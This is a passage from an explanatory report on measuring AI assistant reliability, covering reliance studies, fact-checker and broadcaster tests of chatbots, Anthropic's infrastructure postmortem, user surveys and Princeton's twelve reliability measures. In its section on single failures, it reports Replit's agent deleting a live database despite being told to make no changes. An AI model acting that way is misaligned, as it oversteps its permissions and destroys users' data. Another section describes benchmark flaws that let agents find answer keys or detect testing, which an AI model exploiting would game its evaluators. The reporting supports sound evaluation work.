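The same study also measured the dialect gap from the previous section with real people. The agent, built on GPT-4o, succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The overall gap of 11 points is much larger than the one Yang found by rewriting the same problems. The 11-point gap remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, but other differences between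 the groups may still contribute to it.

Simulated users are still useful for inexpensive, repeatable comparisons. Zhou and colleagues recommend using them to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) uses 442,516 real sessions to check whether simulated conversations follow the same overall patterns as real ones and whether each simulated user keeps to the intended goals.

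### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

People benefit most from an assistant when they accept its correct advice and reject its wrong advice, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. In most of them, participants answered a question alone, saw the AI's advice and then answered again.

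The informative cases are those where the advice differs from the person's first answer. Suppose that on 40 questions the person is wrong and the advice is right, and on another ten the person is right and the advice is wrong. If they switch to the advice on 30 of the 40 and six of the ten, they have accepted 75% of the helpful advice and 60% of the harmful advice. They end up with 24 more right answers than they started with, even though they are bad at spotting the assistant's mistakes.

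*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects among 46 doctors who made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions. The doctors did not learn from the invitation that the model's answers or citations would be wrong on some questions. Reporting only the improvement in accuracy would leave out the risk to patients whose doctor's first decision was right.

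Asking people how much they trust an assistant is a poor substitute for measuring what they do. In the Oxford trial, people who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for health questions, even though they did worse at naming medical conditions.

For a question with one right answer, a simple formula shows how an assistant's reliability and its user's results can come apart. Let p be the chance that the advice is right, given what this user has told the assistant. The user accepts right advice with probability g and wrong advice with probability w, and finds the right answer with probability q after rejecting wrong advice. The user's chance of ending up with the right answer is then

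p·g + (1−p)·(1−w)·q.

If p is 95%, g and w are both 50%, and q is 40%, the user is right 48.5% of the time. Raising the assistant's success rate to 99% adds only 1.2 percentage points. Raising the rate at which the user accepts right advice from 50% to 60% adds 9.5 points, so clearer answers would help a user like this far more than more accurate ones.

People can get better results from a less reliable assistant if it helps them catch its errors. Someone who accepts every answer from an assistant that is right 90% of the time will be right 90% of the time. Another assistant might be right only 80% of the time but show its evidence, so that its user accepts all the right answers and rejects three-quarters of the wrong ones. If the user then finds the right answer in 80% of the cases where they rejected the assistant's, they will be right 92% of the time overall.

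Improving people's reliance is harder than the formula suggests. Researchers have tried measures such as having the AI explain its advice. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, seven studies found that such measures improved reliance, five found that they made it worse, and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies tested people without expertise in the subject, so the mixed results apply mainly to non-experts, who most need help telling good advice from bad.

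## Records of assistants in service and surveys of their users

The models in the Oxford trial were out of date by the time its results appeared. Fact-checkers and journalists can follow public chatbots more closely by asking them about current events and grading the answers. Because they choose the questions, their results don't show how ordinary people word a request or use the reply. But they can catch failures that depend on the date, which a fixed set of exam questions can't.

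### The same questions every day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots were apparently Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the five listed in TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (2026). The staff graded the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand, using five criteria. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

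| Criterion | What the graders looked for |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate claims that represent the evidence correctly |
| Transparency | Good sources, admitted uncertainty, and a clear line between fact and opinion |
| Timeliness | Current information, and some recognition of when it may be out of date |
| Consistency | Materially the same answer over time and when the question is asked in different ways |
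| Civic responsibility | Balance on democratic questions, without amplifying misinformation |

Full Fact's "consistency" covers robustness to wording as well as consistency between identical runs. Consistency can conflict with timeliness. If the government raises a benefit in April, a chatbot that gives the same figure in March and May is wrong in one of those months.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and dependably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind any of the most sensitive questions. But their failures included presenting old figures or policies as current and citing sources erratically. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers changed materially between runs, and one model abandoned a previously coherent answer.

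Several models also gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For example, England charges many adults for prescriptions, and the other three don't. A chatbot that always gives the English rule is right for the roughly 84% of the UK's population who live in England and wrong for the rest. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal the problem, since the answer never changes.

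Asking the same questions daily for ten weeks provides good evidence about those questions but much weaker evidence about others. If a chatbot answered one question correctly on all 70 days, the upper bound on its failure rate for that question would be 4.2%, assuming the days were independent. But even a perfect record on all 22 questions would be compatible with failing up to 12.7% of similar ones, and that assumes the 22 were a random sample. Full Fact plans to publish further assessments over the next year, but the first appears to be the only one so far.

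### New falsehoods and familiar ones

From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters wrote a neutral question about each false claim they were investigating and put it to several models just before publishing their own article. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. ChatGPT, Grok and a Gemini model all identified a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real. Grok also said that a video showed Tel Aviv under attack by Iranian missiles, when it really showed a fire close to Glasgow's main railway station.

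The 39 errors don't give a failure rate, because Full Fact doesn't say how many answers were right. The 39 are entries in a list, and some entries cover more than one model. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 entries from before publication, ChatGPT in nine and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven. Those counts would rank the models fairly only if the reporters had put every question to every model. The reporters were also testing for faults, using claims that were already misleading people, so ordinary questions would produce fewer errors.

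OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact used the channel through which software developers reach the models, so it didn't test the products that most people use. Two of the three Gemini models were also out of date. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves. This objection is important because 27 of the 33 entries involve a picture or video, and a model that can't open a link can only guess what it shows. (It could still say that it can't see the picture, which would be far more useful than calling a fake one real.)

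Google also reported that its public Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact contacted it about the findings, when Full Fact's corrections were already online. The original questions were difficult partly because nobody had published an answer yet.

When the reporters asked again after publishing, many of the models changed their answers, often citing Full Fact's article. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture then got it right. But two Gemini models still identified a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, and Grok corrected one mistake about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but added the false claim that he wasn't the mayor.

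Chatbots seem to do much better with falsehoods that have been circulating for a while. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test that the US broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They wrote questions around false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They asked, for example, why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot caught this error. Across 30 questions, the six chatbots repeated falsehoods uncritically less often than the four search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

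NPR's test is especially useful because it compares chatbots with search engines, which most people would probably use if they didn't ask a chatbot. Full Fact's trial has no such comparison, and someone who searched the web for the Ryanair picture an hour after it appeared might also have been fooled.

### News answers in 14 languages

The broadest study of news answers is the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which the EBU and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. The broadcasters' journalists assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. They graded more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a companion toolkit by the EBU and BBC.

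The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included cases where an assistant credited a broadcaster with a false claim it had never made. Some news reports presented the 45% as an error rate. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* does so in its headline, but its text gives the share of answers with major accuracy errors as 20%. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 81% of answers had a problem when minor ones are included. The failure rate therefore depends on which problems are counted as failures.

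The rate of problems also depends heavily on the assistant. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers and significant sourcing problems in 72%, while the other three assistants each had significant sourcing problems in less than 25%. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three had significant problems in about 35% of theirs on average, and significant sourcing problems in about 17%. The EBU (2025) is right that the problem is systemic and not tied to any language, market or assistant, in the sense that every assistant had it, but Gemini users were about twice as likely as other users to encounter it.

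The assistants were improving. In an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems. In the larger study, the figure for BBC questions was 37%. This is the figure to compare with the 51%, because the overall 45% includes questions from 21 other broadcasters, which weren't part of the earlier study.

The journalists' employers compete with AI assistants for readers, and the EBU is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws against misleading answers. The grades are still worth considering, but they would be more convincing if people outside the news business regraded a sample. The EBU said in 2025 that it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. It doesn't appear to have published another round, so nobody knows whether newer products have kept improving on the same test.

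### When the service changes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a widely reported 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared that year's March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of correct answers to questions about whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was checking whether the numbers were prime, and a test of composite numbers would have shown a large improvement. The June version had also started to put formatting marks around its code. The researchers ran each reply without removing these marks, so a correct program could fail.

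The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but not that its ability had declined. The distinction wouldn't have mattered to some users. Any company software that ran GPT-4's replies directly as code stopped working in June, even though a person reading the same replies might have found them better than before.

An assistant can get worse even when the provider hasn't changed the model. In August 2025, some users of Claude began to complain about poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

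| Fault | When | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | From 5 August, with a fix on 4 September | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the answers were worse |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Three models occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious mistakes in code |
| Choice of words | Late August to 4 September for one model and 12 September for another | A shortcut for finding the likeliest next fragments of text sometimes returned completely wrong ones |

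The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

The fault affected some users more than others because the system tended to send a person's follow-up messages to the server that had handled the first one. Suppose 0.8% of requests go wrong and each user sends 50. If the system routed each request at random, about a third of users would get at least one bad answer, and few would get more than one or two. If each user always stayed on the same server, 0.8% of users would get 50 bad answers and everyone else would get none. The average is the same, but in the second case a few people would reasonably conclude that the assistant was broken, while everyone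 else would see no problem. Anthropic describes the reports it received as confusing and contradictory.

The share of requests misrouted also depended on where customers bought access. For Sonnet 4, it was at most 0.18% through Amazon's cloud service and below 0.0004% through Google's. A claim about the model's reliability that month would therefore have been far too vague without the supplier's name.

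Anthropic's tests didn't catch the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes and partly because the results were noisy. Suppose, for illustration, that a test has 1,000 questions and the model normally has a 90% chance of getting each one right. Two runs on a healthy service can easily differ by 2.6 points by chance. If misrouted requests fail twice as often as others, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the score by less than 0.1 points, and misrouting 16% lowers it by only 1.6.

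Outside testers would have had even less chance of noticing the misrouting. A tester sending 22 questions a day, the number that Full Fact graded, would have had about a 16% chance of getting at least one misrouted answer on a given day in early August. They would then have had to recognise it as a fault rather than ordinary variation between runs.

An uptime figure would not have reflected any of the three faults, because the servers kept replying. A service with 99.9% uptime is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, but the routing fault lasted a full 30 days. Anthropic listed the problem on its public status page, in *Model output quality* (2025), about a month after the first fault began.

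Anthropic says it never lowers quality to cope with demand. Since the faults, it has developed more sensitive tests, which it plans to run continuously on the live service. Testing on the live service may matter more than the added sensitivity, because differences between the test set-up and the real service also caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts.

### Single failures

Some of the best-known evidence about unreliable assistants comes from single cases. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. In 2024, the news site The Markup reported that New York City's chatbot for business owners had told them they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal.

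These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because nobody has published the number of sessions in which Replit's agent left the database alone or the number of correct answers New York's chatbot gave. News coverage also favors dramatic failures, since reporters have little reason to write about an agent that did as it was told.

Single cases may be the only evidence of very rare disasters. If an agent destroys valuable data once in a million sessions, testers would need about three million sessions without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. A company can still learn from one case without knowing the rate. After its agent deleted data, Replit separated the databases the agent uses for development from the live ones, which is worth doing whether the chance of a deletion is one in a thousand or one in a million.

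### What users say worries them

Surveys of users can cover the whole range of tasks people bring to assistants, which no set of test questions does. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) is by far the largest. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview conducted by a version of Claude. The 80,508 participants lived in 159 countries, used 70 languages, and talked about AI in general, not only Claude.

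The interviewer first asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and later whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". People answered in their own words, and Claude sorted each person's answers into as many categories as applied. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3% and loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. The average person raised 2.3 concerns, and about 11% raised none.

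Chance can't explain a four-point gap among 80,000 people, but the way Claude sorted the answers might. The category for unreliability includes invented facts, fake citations, and checking that takes so long that it defeats the purpose. Misinformation is a separate category, at 13.6%, but one of the quotations used to illustrate it is about reliability. In it, an American complains that an assistant which sounds sure and is often wrong imposes a permanent "fact-check tax". But if Anthropic had also combined worries about jobs with worries about AI replacing creative work and life purpose (11.7%), that category might have come first.

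The concern people mention most often isn't necessarily the one they care about most. Anthropic notes that unreliability was one of several worries for many people, and that concern about jobs best predicted how someone felt about AI overall.

Another count in the same study is probably more informative about reliability, because it separates what people had experienced from what they expected. At some point in the interview, 37% of people described AI's unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and 79% of them had seen the problem themselves. But fewer than half of those who worried that AI would erode people's thinking had seen that happen. Only 22% said that AI helped them make better decisions. Anthropic compared benefits with matching harms in five areas, including learning and saving time, and decision-making was the only one where more people mentioned the harm.

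Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliable answers themselves, yet lawyers also reported actual benefits for decision-making at the highest rate of any profession. This fits the model of checking, which would predict that people who can tell a good answer from a bad one both benefit from an assistant and see most of its mistakes.

Anthropic acknowledges that the sample included only active Claude users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. This excludes people who gave up on assistants after a few bad answers and people who never tried one. Asking about hopes before concerns may also have made the interviews more positive.

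YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, an independent survey of the British public, suggests that trust in chatbots is higher among people who use AI daily to find facts, but lower among users who frequently encounter invented information. Of the daily users, 43% gave chatbots at least six out of ten for trustworthiness, the same share that gave broadsheet newspapers that score. Among people who had never used AI, 3% did. Among those who used AI for facts, 21% of people who frequently encountered invented information gave chatbots six or more, compared with 35% of people who encountered it rarely or never.

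*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) surveyed people in the UK about the months before the 2024 election. About a third of chatbot users had used one to look into politics or current affairs. Of those, 87% found the chatbot more accurate than inaccurate and 89% found it useful. This is compatible with the broadcasters' results, since an assistant with major accuracy errors in 20% of its answers is still more accurate than inaccurate. But the accuracy question is a weak measure of reliability, because users could give the same reply about an assistant that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time.

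### Unnoticed mistakes

People can report only the mistakes they notice. Suppose two people each get 100 answers, ten of them wrong. The first checks carefully, catches eight mistakes and acts on the remaining two. The second hardly checks, catches one and acts on nine. In a survey, the first person will say that the assistant often makes things up, and the second will say that it rarely does, even though it harmed the second person more.

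YouGov's finding that one in nine daily fact-finders said they had never encountered an invented answer is hard to interpret, because some of them may ask only easy questions and others may not have noticed. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), a commentary in the trade magazine Press Gazette, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links ChatGPT gives. Faulty sourcing was the most common serious problem the broadcasters found, and a person who never opens the links is unlikely to discover it.

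Popularity is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a widely used assistant can be less accurate than its rivals. The British consumer organisation Which? tested several assistants on everyday questions and found them useful for basic research, but they made too many mistakes, such as getting the annual limit on tax-free savings wrong. ChatGPT got the second-lowest score, although almost half of the AI users in the organisation's survey used it, so its popularity evidently didn't come from being the most accurate. People may prefer it for good reasons that the test didn't cover.

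### Worry alongside growing use

People keep using assistants more despite their concern about unreliability. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports a survey by the regulator Ofcom, which found that one in five people in the UK now use AI to get news. Economists often give more weight to what people do than to what they say, and by that standard the worry looks minor.

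Some people don't choose to use an assistant, though. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* cites Google's figure of 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. Google shows them by default in most searches, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people want them. Employers may also require staff to use an assistant, and in the earlier example of the worker and the employer, the person who chose to use it wasn't the one most affected by its mistakes.

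Even when people choose freely, they can use assistants more while still worrying about them, because they can choose which tasks to hand over. Someone might ask an assistant to draft emails and suggest recipes but never to work out their tax. Their use shows that the assistant is worth having for the first two tasks, while worry may be why they still do the third themselves.

Under the break-even model, usage figures are a poor guide to the value of better reliability. If a mistake on a task does as much harm as a right answer does good, raising the success rate from 90% to 95% increases the value of each request from 0.8 to 0.9. People already use the assistant for such tasks and would hardly notice the difference. If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the same improvement raises the value from 0 to 0.5, a gain five times as large. At 90%, hardly anyone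 uses an assistant for these tasks without checking its work, so they barely appear in the records of current use.

When users say they worry about an assistant's mistakes, that is some evidence that they keep certain tasks from it, but it doesn't show how many tasks there are or how much they matter. A survey could measure this better by asking people which tasks they don't give an assistant and how rare its mistakes would have to be before they did. It would also need to include people who have stopped using assistants, since some of them presumably stopped because of the mistakes.

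## Twelve reliability measures applied to two years of model releases

Most of the tests described so far measure one aspect of reliability, each on a different set of models. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured several aspects together on the same agents. The final version of their paper, from June 2026, covers 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They conclude that the models became much more accurate over that time but only slightly more reliable.

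That conclusion depends on how the twelve measures work. Some of them give an agent a better score for failing every time, and another mostly rises and falls with accuracy.

### Four dimensions from aviation and nuclear power

Rabanser and colleagues found four concerns that recur across industries where failures can kill people. A reactor's protection system has to respond the same way whenever conditions call for a shutdown, which corresponds to consistency in an agent. Aircraft equipment has to keep working through extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning, which corresponds to robustness. Nuclear engineers model the ways a plant can fail and how likely each one is, which corresponds to predictability, or how well an agent's stated confidence indicates when it will fail. Safety corresponds to the stricter limits that regulators set on worse failures. In aviation, the target is one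 catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Those industries state their requirements as probabilities under defined conditions, much like the billing company's limit of 2.5% of disputes. The Princeton scores aren't probabilities, so an overall reliability of 0.86 can't be used in the break-even model. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this, arguing that agents don't yet have an agreed definition of failure, a fixed mix of tasks or stable operating conditions. They offer the scores as a working measure in the meantime.

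### Tasks and conditions

The agents attempted two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps, and people typically get over 90% of them right. The other set comes from τ-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k. The researchers used only its airline tasks and dropped 24 of the 50 because of errors in the tasks. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page on the remaining 26, some of the discarded tasks had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy.

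GAIA had problems too. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of the results, describes three ways agents could find the answers or learn that they were being tested. A folder they could open contained the answer key, file names revealed the benchmark, and some websites hosted copies of the questions and answers. The researchers fixed all three problems before the final version. They also fixed a fault that made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, so scores from earlier versions aren't comparable with the current ones.

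The protocol calls for five runs of each task. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran on their defaults. Each agent ran with one set of supporting software per benchmark, and different software could have produced different results.

The researchers then repeated the tasks under altered conditions. GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, fragments and small typing errors. The researchers changed the environment by renaming database fields and reformatting times, such as "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". They injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20% of calls to tools and outside services.

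Faults reached the agents in far fewer than 20% of calls. In the paper's outline of the code, the software around the agent retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so only about 2% of calls (10.5% of the original 20%) end in a fault that reaches the agent.

### Outcome consistency

The outcome consistency score mentioned earlier is the average of (2p−1)² over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. Two runs of the same task have the same result with probability p² + (1−p)², which equals [1 + (2p−1)²]/2. A score of 0.8 therefore means that two runs of the same task agree 90% of the time on average, and a score of 0 means that they agree half the time.

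The formula gives odd results when an agent improves from a low base. If its success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0, though few users would say the agent had become less reliable. A further rise to 90% only brings the score back to 0.64. A series of models could therefore improve steadily for years while its average consistency stayed flat.

A small number of runs also inflates the score. With five runs, a task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04, so a task that the agent solves half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. If C is the true score and K is the number of runs, the average measured score is C + (1−C)/K. The highest outcome consistency on GAIA, 0.84, would correspond to a true score of about 0.80.

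The bias is probably larger on τ-bench, because the published scores there seem to come from three runs per task. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5%. This matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three for each of the 26 tasks), but no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five per task). The consistency scores also fit three runs. With three runs, a task with mixed results always scores 1/9, so we can calculate how many of the 26 tasks had mixed results. The table shows this count for seven models, using that page, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *Provider* page on Google.

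| Model | Released | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 71.8% | 0.66 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 59.0% | 0.73 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 82.1% | 0.79 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 5 |
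| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 4 |

Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 differ by only two mixed tasks, so the measure shows little progress between them. But these figures imply that GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 tasks in all three runs (about 70%), while Claude 3 Haiku solved at most three (12%). Claude 3 Haiku got most of its score by failing at least 16 tasks every time.

The same thing happens on GAIA, where the least accurate of the 15 agents got 12.9% of the questions right but tied for the highest outcome consistency, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to approach a task. That may be part of the reason, but smaller models also fail more tasks every time, and failing every time counts as consistent. The paper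 gives this as the likely reason some models seem more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions than on its easier ones.

### A corrected formula

The paper's preprint used a different formula, which Princeton's *Methodology* page still displayed in March 2026. The formula divided the estimated variance of a task's results by p(1−p) and subtracted that ratio from 1. The standard estimate of variance divides by K−1 instead of K, so with five runs the ratio was 1.25 for every task with mixed results. Each of these tasks therefore scored −0.25, which the software raised to zero.

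The preprint's "consistency" was therefore just the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed. An agent that succeeded four times out of five scored 0 on that task and now scores 0.36. Four readers independently reported the mistake. In older results on Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, outcome consistency ranges from 0.52 to 0.72, compared with 0.58 to 0.84 now, although the set of models and the test set-up have also changed. (The accidental measure was easier to understand than the intended one, and it wouldn't be a bad thing to report.)

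### Doing the task the same way

The other consistency measures compare the agent's methods and resource use. One checks whether successful runs contain the same mix of actions, and another whether the actions come in the same order. Suppose a coding agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, and searches, edits, reads and tests in the next. The mix scores 1 because it is identical, and the order scores 0.5 because two of the four positions differ.

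Agents scored higher for repeating the same mix of actions across runs than for repeating the same order. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and attribute it to unstable planning. Some of the gap follows from how the measures are defined, because two runs with the same order of actions must also have the same mix, while two runs with the same mix can differ in order.

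The fourth measure is resource consistency, which covers the use of resources such as time, money and model calls. The score is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of each resource's use divided by its mean, averaged across resources. If resource use typically varies by half its average, the score is about 0.61. GAIA scores range from 0.54 to 0.77, so a company would struggle to predict the bill for a single task. Resource use also became less predictable on harder questions, where Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions.

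It is debatable whether users should want an agent to follow the same steps each time. An auditor might, because a fixed procedure is easier to check. But an agent that can try another route can cope better when a website is down. Rabanser and colleagues reply that people who value flexibility can leave out the two measures of method. Doing so would make recent progress look slightly better. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the overall consistency score on GAIA rose by 0.05, and it would have risen by 0.08 without them.

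### Robustness

Each of the three robustness scores is a ratio:

min(accuracy under altered conditions ÷ normal accuracy, 1)

The cap at 1 prevents an agent from earning extra credit for doing better under altered conditions, so a score of 1 can mean either that the changes had no effect or that the agent did better with them. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, scored 1.000 for both faults and reworded requests on τ-bench. Even if a change makes no real difference, measured accuracy will vary by chance to a little above or below normal. The cap removes only the gains, so the average score comes out slightly below 1.

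A ratio of accuracies also isn't very informative about agents that are nearly always right. Suppose rewording lowers one agent's accuracy from 99% to 94% and another's from 20% to 19%. Both score about 0.95, but the first agent now fails six times as often, while someone using the second would barely notice a change.

On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for robustness to faults, and the other scored 0.62. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope well with technical failures but not with rewording. The retries probably explain much of the difference, since most of the faults disappeared before the agent could see them, so the fault scores are weak evidence of how agents perform when a tool stays broken.

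Scores for handling reworded requests on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Rewording did less damage on τ-bench, where an agent has only a few valid actions. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a completely different web search. Some of the losses may also come from rewrites that changed the question, since the only checks the paper describes removed formatting marks and very short rewrites. Romanou and colleagues, by contrast, had people check the riskiest changes in their tests.

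### Predictability

After finishing each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. Three measures compare these ratings with the results.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the agent is right. The researchers sort the results into ten bands by confidence and calculate

1 − Σ (n_b/N) · |y_b − c_b|

where N is the total number of results, n_b is the number in band b, y_b is the share of those that were successes, and c_b is the average confidence. An agent that says 80% and is right 80% of the time has a perfect score.

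Discrimination is the ability of stated confidence to separate successes from failures. The researchers take every possible pair of one success and one failure, and count how often the success had the higher confidence:

(pairs in which the success has higher confidence + half of the ties) ÷ (number of successes × number of failures)

A score of 1 means that every success had higher confidence than every failure, while 0.5 is no better than guessing.

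The Brier score reflects both properties. It is

1 − (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

where c_i is the confidence in result i, from 0 to 1, and y_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (Statisticians usually leave out the subtraction from 1, so that lower is better.)

Suppose two agents each get eight of ten tasks right. One states 80% confidence every time, while the other states 90% on the tasks it got right and 60% on the ones it got wrong.

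| Agent | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| States 90% when right, 60% when wrong | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. With the second, the user can check the two low-confidence answers and find both mistakes. An agent that can't signal doubt can cost a company money. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Air Canada's chatbot, which wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay damages.

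The study finds that calibration has clearly improved in recent models, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the better calibration on GAIA. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of the questions correctly and scored 0.88 for calibration, far above the 0.63 it would have scored by claiming certainty every time.

For other models, the improvement may be a side effect of higher accuracy. An agent that always states 100% confidence has calibration and Brier scores equal to its accuracy. On τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 59.0% and a Brier score of 0.60, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had 80.8% and 0.82. Both Brier scores are about what the models would have received if they had claimed certainty on every task, so the rise came almost entirely from higher accuracy. Discrimination barely changed on τ-bench, from 0.53 to 0.52, and fell on GAIA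 from 0.77 to 0.57.

The paper uses the Brier score alone as its score for predictability. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, averaged over the two benchmarks, predictability and accuracy have a correlation of about 0.93, so the predictability score adds little to an ordinary benchmark score. Discrimination would have been a better measure for anyone who wants to know which answers to trust.

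A favourable review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, raises the further problem that an agent's answer about its own confidence can depend on how the question is phrased. Rabanser and colleagues defend asking the agent on the grounds that ordinary customers have no other method, since providers don't reveal the probabilities inside their leading models.

### Safety

To measure safety, GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. It also rated how serious each problem was. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. The safety score is

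1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in about 64% of runs and had a safety score of 0.55, while GPT-5.5 broke one in about 6% and had a score of 0.96. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the average severity of GPT-5.5's violations was 0.6, slightly worse than medium. That average comes from only about five runs, so it could easily change.

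The PREreview reviewer points out that the judge's reliability is unknown. The judge, GPT-4o, is also older than most of the agents it judged and may miss subtle policy violations. The finding that violations became much rarer is easier to trust than the exact severity assigned to those that remain.

Rabanser and colleagues also argue that tests like these, run before release, could have identified the weakness that led Replit's agent to delete a database. This is plausible, but they didn't run the measures on that agent, and it is easier to choose the right test once an accident has happened.

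### One overall score

The paper's overall reliability score is

(consistency + predictability + robustness) ÷ 3

Safety is left out of the headline trend to avoid hiding rare disasters, so the trend also excludes one of the areas where agents improved most.

Consistency is the average of the scores for outcomes, methods and resources. Robustness is the average of the scores for faults, environment and wording. Predictability is the Brier score alone, so the Brier score counts for a third of the total, while outcome consistency counts for a ninth. An agent whose outcomes went from completely inconsistent to completely consistent would gain only 0.11 overall.

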